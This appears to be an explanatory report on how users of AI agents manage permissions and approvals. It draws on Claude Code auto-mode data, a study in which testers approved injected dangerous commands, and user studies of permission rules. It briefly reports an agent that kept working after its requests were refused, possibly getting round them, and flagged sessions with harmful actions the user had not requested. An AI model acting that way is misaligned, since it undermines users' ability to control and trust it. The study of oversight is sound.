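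The provider could also put an "always allow" button in the prompt for half of its users and keep it in a settings menu for the rest. The effort explanation predicts many more mandates in the first group. If inertia keeps those mandates in place, few of the additional users should revoke them, even if they say in a survey that they would prefer to approve purchases themselves.

Users will probably raise spending limits more often than they lower them, with most increases coming just after the agent hits a limit. They will probably seldom lower a limit that the agent never comes close to. If users regularly reviewed their limits, cuts would be more common and would depend less on interruptions.

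Independent reviewers could check a random sample of purchases for wrong items and poor prices. If users override mainly what they notice, they should correct a larger share of wrong items than of poor prices. The reviewers would have to compare errors that cost about the same, because a user may notice a small overcharge and decide it isn't worth her time.

When a provider replaces an agent's model, it could prominently notify one random group of users and send another group an equally prominent message about something else. If only the first group began to revoke mandates or override more purchases, some of the second group's inaction would probably be due to not knowing about the change.

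The most direct test would involve users who had left their mandates unchanged for six months. The provider would show a random half of them everything the agent had bought in the past month and require them to keep the mandate or end it. If users were satisfied, nearly all of the first half should keep it, and the two halves should end their mandates at similar rates. If many in the first half ended theirs while few in the other half did, then leaving a mandate unchanged would have been poor evidence of approval.

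## What users of AI agents do with permission settings

Much of the evidence on how people handle an agent's permissions comes from programmers, who were the first to use AI agents on a large scale. Their agents edit files and run commands instead of buying groceries, but programmers also choose between approving each action and letting the agent act without asking.

### How programmers moved to auto-approve

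Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed its settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions on full auto-approve, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

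Anthropic reads the gradual rise in auto-approve use as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit them. Users also had a reason to switch unrelated to trust, since turning on auto-approve once saves them the effort of approving each action.

Part of the rise may come from heavy users who preferred auto-approve from the start, rather than from people switching to it. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

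Suppose 1,000 people begin using an agent, and 200 of them always auto-approve while the other 800 never do. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second reach 750 sessions, 60 people who auto-approve and 80 who don't will remain. The share of users who auto-approve will have risen from 20% to 43%, although nobody has changed a setting. Anthropic could measure this effect by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

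### Whether experienced users keep watching

Claude Code users can also override the agent by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, where a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw their agents, but had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The technology news site The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often." The rate of interruptions nearly doubled with experience, but 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without one.

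The change of setting alone would explain some of the increase. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad command at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. But if the interruption rate under each setting stayed fixed, a rise in auto-approve from 20% to 40% of turns would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted at a rate of 21% on auto-approve and 1% when approving each action. A gap that large seems unlikely, so something else probably contributed. Experienced users may have been watching more closely or, as Anthropic acknowledges, giving the agent harder tasks that needed more guidance.

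Users also interrupted agents for many reasons besides catching mistakes. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was adding technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5%, the user had changed their mind. An interruption is good evidence that the user was paying attention, but weaker evidence that the agent had done something wrong.

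Users can also override an agent less often because it has improved. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff probably had less to correct, though the drop in interventions alone could look like a loss of interest.

Anthropic also found less supervision of complex work on its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. The true shares are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none.

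Programming is also unusually easy to supervise. A programmer can run the agent's code and see whether it works before anyone else uses it. A shopper has no similar test for a poor price, so she may take longer to learn when to trust her agent, or may come to trust it without good reason.

### When auto-approve became the default

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, an option in which software, rather than the user, checks each action. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that auto mode was first available on Team plans, where an administrator had to enable it. The standard setting still required the user to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

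Many users had already loosened that setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June:

- 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.
- 49.5% of people who used the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through.

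Programmers left per-action approval in numbers rarely seen among retirement savers, except when a savings default is as unsuitable as the British 12% contribution rate. But per-action approval interrupts people, which a payroll default never does. Programmers' readiness to leave it is therefore weak evidence about how long they would keep a default that doesn't interrupt them.

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default on August 14 for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in.

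Auto mode is a form of auto-approve in which a program called a classifier checks each action and tries to block any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude Code looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking for approval. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic still recommends that people review high-risk changes themselves.

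Anthropic treated users differently depending on whether they had ever chosen a setting. Users who had never chosen one received a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Those who had set a different default might see a single message asking whether they wanted to switch. The US enrollment rules for 2028 similarly distinguish between people who have recorded a choice and people who haven't. Under both rules, someone who never made a choice because they liked the old arrangement is treated as undecided.

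Some employers choose the default permission setting for their employees. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A programmer there who works in auto mode may not have deliberately chosen it, just as a new employee who is automatically enrolled at a 3% contribution rate may not have deliberately chosen that rate.

#### Who switched back

A user can leave auto mode by pressing two keys. Neither Anthropic's August announcement nor its October update gives the share of users who have gone back to approving each action.

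The share of users who switch back to manual approval would depend on what Anthropic counted. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes Kai, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who uses auto mode for all his coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he returns to manual approval and checks each review before it goes out. A count of users who had ever switched back would include him, even though he prefers auto mode for most of what he does. His habit also suggests that some people choose a setting to suit the task, although one example from a company's promotional material can't show how many do.

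Anthropic could still learn a good deal about inertia by comparing people who joined before and after the default changed, as Madrian and Shea did with the health company's employees. But some of the difference between the two groups' settings would come from the change in the product rather than from inertia, because auto mode has a safety check that the older auto-approve lacked. People who refused the older version might have gladly chosen auto mode.

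On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, on the same three plans. Many people who use these apps are not programmers. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that its published data are specific to Claude Code.

### How much an approval is worth

Anthropic argued for the change partly by claiming that many people had stopped reading what they approved. Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission prompts (an earlier figure was 93%), but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

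Most permission prompts concern routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a careful user might approve 97% of them. The comparison with plans helps only a little, because a user may reject a plan when she has thought of a better way to do the work, while a prompt may only concern whether the agent can run a test. The 39% shows that these users do refuse when they have an objection, but not how many objectionable commands they approve.

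To measure that, Anthropic had to know which commands were dangerous. It paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to take part in what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

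The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Readers can use the published counts to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers behaved like ordinary users, an approval is almost no evidence that someone has judged a command safe. Even if people approved every safe command, a command with a 50% chance of being dangerous would still have a 46% chance of being dangerous after someone approved it.

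Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as the prompts mounted up, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize. Fatigue is a likely reason for the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through quickly from the start.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and it published them to explain a change in a product it sells. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything they owned. A programmer might read more carefully when a command could delete her own work. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual.

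Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the sessions and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so they may have used auto mode for safer tasks. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions and are not estimates of how often Claude Code causes harm.

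The decline in attention may be smaller with purchases. A programmer can face 50 prompts in an afternoon, whereas a household whose agent orders groceries once a week would take almost a year to see that many. Each purchase prompt would also show a price, which most people find easier to judge than a shell command. But people could come to approve a weekly prompt for nearly the same order just as automatically.

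### When people write their own rules

A user might avoid both constant prompts and blind trust by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this idea with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through one simulated day in which it attempted 18 actions. Their instructions called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those instructions and included buying $12 travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

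Participants used one of three designs:

- With per-action approval, they accepted or refused all 18 actions.
- With automated review, an AI model had allowed eight actions in advance and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions.
- With written rules, participants chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

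| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that ran | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Approvals of unrequested purchases, when prompted | 34% | 44% | 61% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustments, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people with per-action approval, with a margin of error from 8 to 32 points. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of people with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time they saved compared with per-action approval was too small to distinguish from chance.

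The rules were weak mainly because they left most decisions for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 on spending. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran under the written rules, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked them, and the other 15 ran automatically.

"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. A person who wants her airport ride but not a lounge pass can't express that with one rule for all spending. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone about two examples in each category, and most people who answered differently for the two then chose "ask." But broad categories don't fully explain these choices. In 22 cases, a participant had given the same answer, "allow" or "never," to both examples, but participants chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases. The assistant's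 attempts to read private data were never part of the assigned task, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that category.

#### Why the approval rate was higher

People who had written rules approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people under per-action approval. This might be because different kinds of people saw the prompts. Anyone who chose "never" for spending saw no prompts about purchases, so the most cautious people were missing from the count.

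But the missing people are too few to account for the gap. With written rules, participants approved 38 of the 62 unrequested purchases they saw. If the four people who had not chosen "ask" for spending had seen both purchases and refused them, the rate would still have been 38 out of 70, or 54%, compared with 34% with per-action approval.

Yan's data do not explain the rest of the difference. People who wrote a rule may have felt that they had already taken precautions, or may have thought that a prompt under their own rule was more likely to concern something acceptable. Testing these explanations would require asking participants for their reasons or varying the wording of the prompts.

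Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the written rules, because that group was small. The later recruits did not create the result, since among the original participants, those with written rules blocked 25 percentage points less than those with per-action approval.

The experiment also shows how far people's stated preferences can differ from what they approve. When prompted, participants with written rules approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take on its own. Some may have reconsidered after seeing the details, and a few may have thought that being asked first made the action acceptable. Whatever the reason, a survey of what people would let an agent buy would be a poor substitute for records of what they let it buy.

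People felt similarly in control under all three designs, although the number of unrequested actions that ran differed considerably. But no real money was at stake, and people might well refuse a $25 lounge pass if it were charged to their own card. People also wanted some of the unrequested actions. For example, nearly everyone approved the assistant's offer to call the airport and confirm the flight.

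Under automated review, the model sent every unrequested action to the participants, who still allowed 46% of them. Claude Code could have the same weakness, because it sometimes asks the user for permission after the classifier has blocked an action. Anthropic's 89% figure is how often the classifier stopped a command, before any user could overrule it.

### Narrower permissions

People may grant standing permission more readily when it covers less. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant and decide whether it could share particular pieces of their data. Participants could answer yes or no, and could make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

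| Domain | Always share | Never share | Ask again next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All eight domains | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

About 44% of these answers settled the matter permanently, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment. Wu and colleagues asked about one kind of data for one kind of request, while Yan asked about whole categories such as spending. The narrower question may have been easier to settle, but data sharing also differs from spending, and the studies differed in other ways. A mandate for $150 of groceries a week from two shops is narrower than a general permission to spend, so people might accept it more readily than Yan's results suggest.

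People were less willing to give permanent permission for shopping and finance than for entertainment. Their answers also varied more within shopping, finance and travel than within other domains. In finance, for example, some people let the assistant share their savings goals but not their bank account numbers, so a single "finance" setting would not have suited them.

When some of the requests in the study included data that the task did not need, 79% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68% when the requests were correct. This suggests that many people notice when an agent asks for too much. But when participants mistakenly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, so their refusals protected them mainly when they could see that something was wrong.

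### Habit, fatigue and repeated approval

Wu and colleagues also built a program that predicts a person's permission decisions from her earlier ones and from those of similar people. It was right 85% of the time. A provider could use such a program to approve actions on a user's behalf, but her reasons for approving earlier actions would then matter.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied those reasons among software practitioners. They interviewed 18 people who used AI agents, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Nearly half of the 107 said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. People could choose more than one answer, and some probably do all three at different times.

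A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said that reviewing requests defeated the purpose of using a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something." Another said they had three hours to finish a job and decided not to read anything, only to test the result afterward.

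These people had different reasons for clicking "allow." The first may have learned that such requests were usually harmless, which is a sensible reason to check fewer of them. The second wanted to save time, and the third had a deadline and planned to check the work later. A record of their approvals would not show these reasons. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that a provider should not treat repeated approval by itself as evidence that a user wants future requests approved for her. A program trained on tired people's approvals could learn to approve the kinds of requests they had approved without reading.

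Many practitioners believe they still pay attention to the riskier requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain greater access to the computer, and 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while they worked. Selective checking of this kind would let someone delegate safely. However, Anthropic's testers mostly approved dangerous commands, and approved more of them after many prompts. The two groups may have differed, but people may also overestimate how reliably they notice dangerous requests.

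The researchers recruited volunteers for the survey through professional contacts, social media and online forums. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to answer. Respondents who had become careless without realizing it could not have reported it.

About 22% of the practitioners surveyed refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time. Because they chose the setting that takes more effort, their choice is better evidence of what they want than the same setting left in place by default.

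Refusing an action does not always stop what the user objects to. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, it stopped asking but kept working. He could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusals. A provider's records might list each refusal as a successful override, even if the agent then achieved the same result in another way. Similarly, if a user rejects a $40 blender, a shopping agent might order a $38 one from another shop unless she tells it that she doesn't want a blender at all.

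### Agents that handle payments

None of these studies recorded how often people revoked a mandate to spend real money or overrode a real purchase. Yan's purchases were simulated, and Wu and colleagues asked only about sharing data. Finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent of the activity in Anthropic's API study. Trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous uses Anthropic identified, but the company could not tell whether the trades were real.

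Anthropic has been more cautious about payments than about code. In October 2026, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported on Claude Duet, a new app whose agent monitors a user's connected accounts and carries out tasks while she is away. Anthropic designed it mainly for small business owners and first offered it to US subscribers through a waiting list. The agent can read and draft documents on its own, but it must show the user each payment and get her consent before making it. It must also ask before sending a message, signing a document or deleting anything. It can't trade securities or move money between accounts, even with her approval.

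An owner who uses Claude Duet for a year without changing its settings will have approved every payment individually. A low revocation rate would be weak evidence of whether she was in control, because the agent could not spend anything without her consent. More useful figures would be the number of payments she refused and the number she approved but later regretted or tried to reverse.
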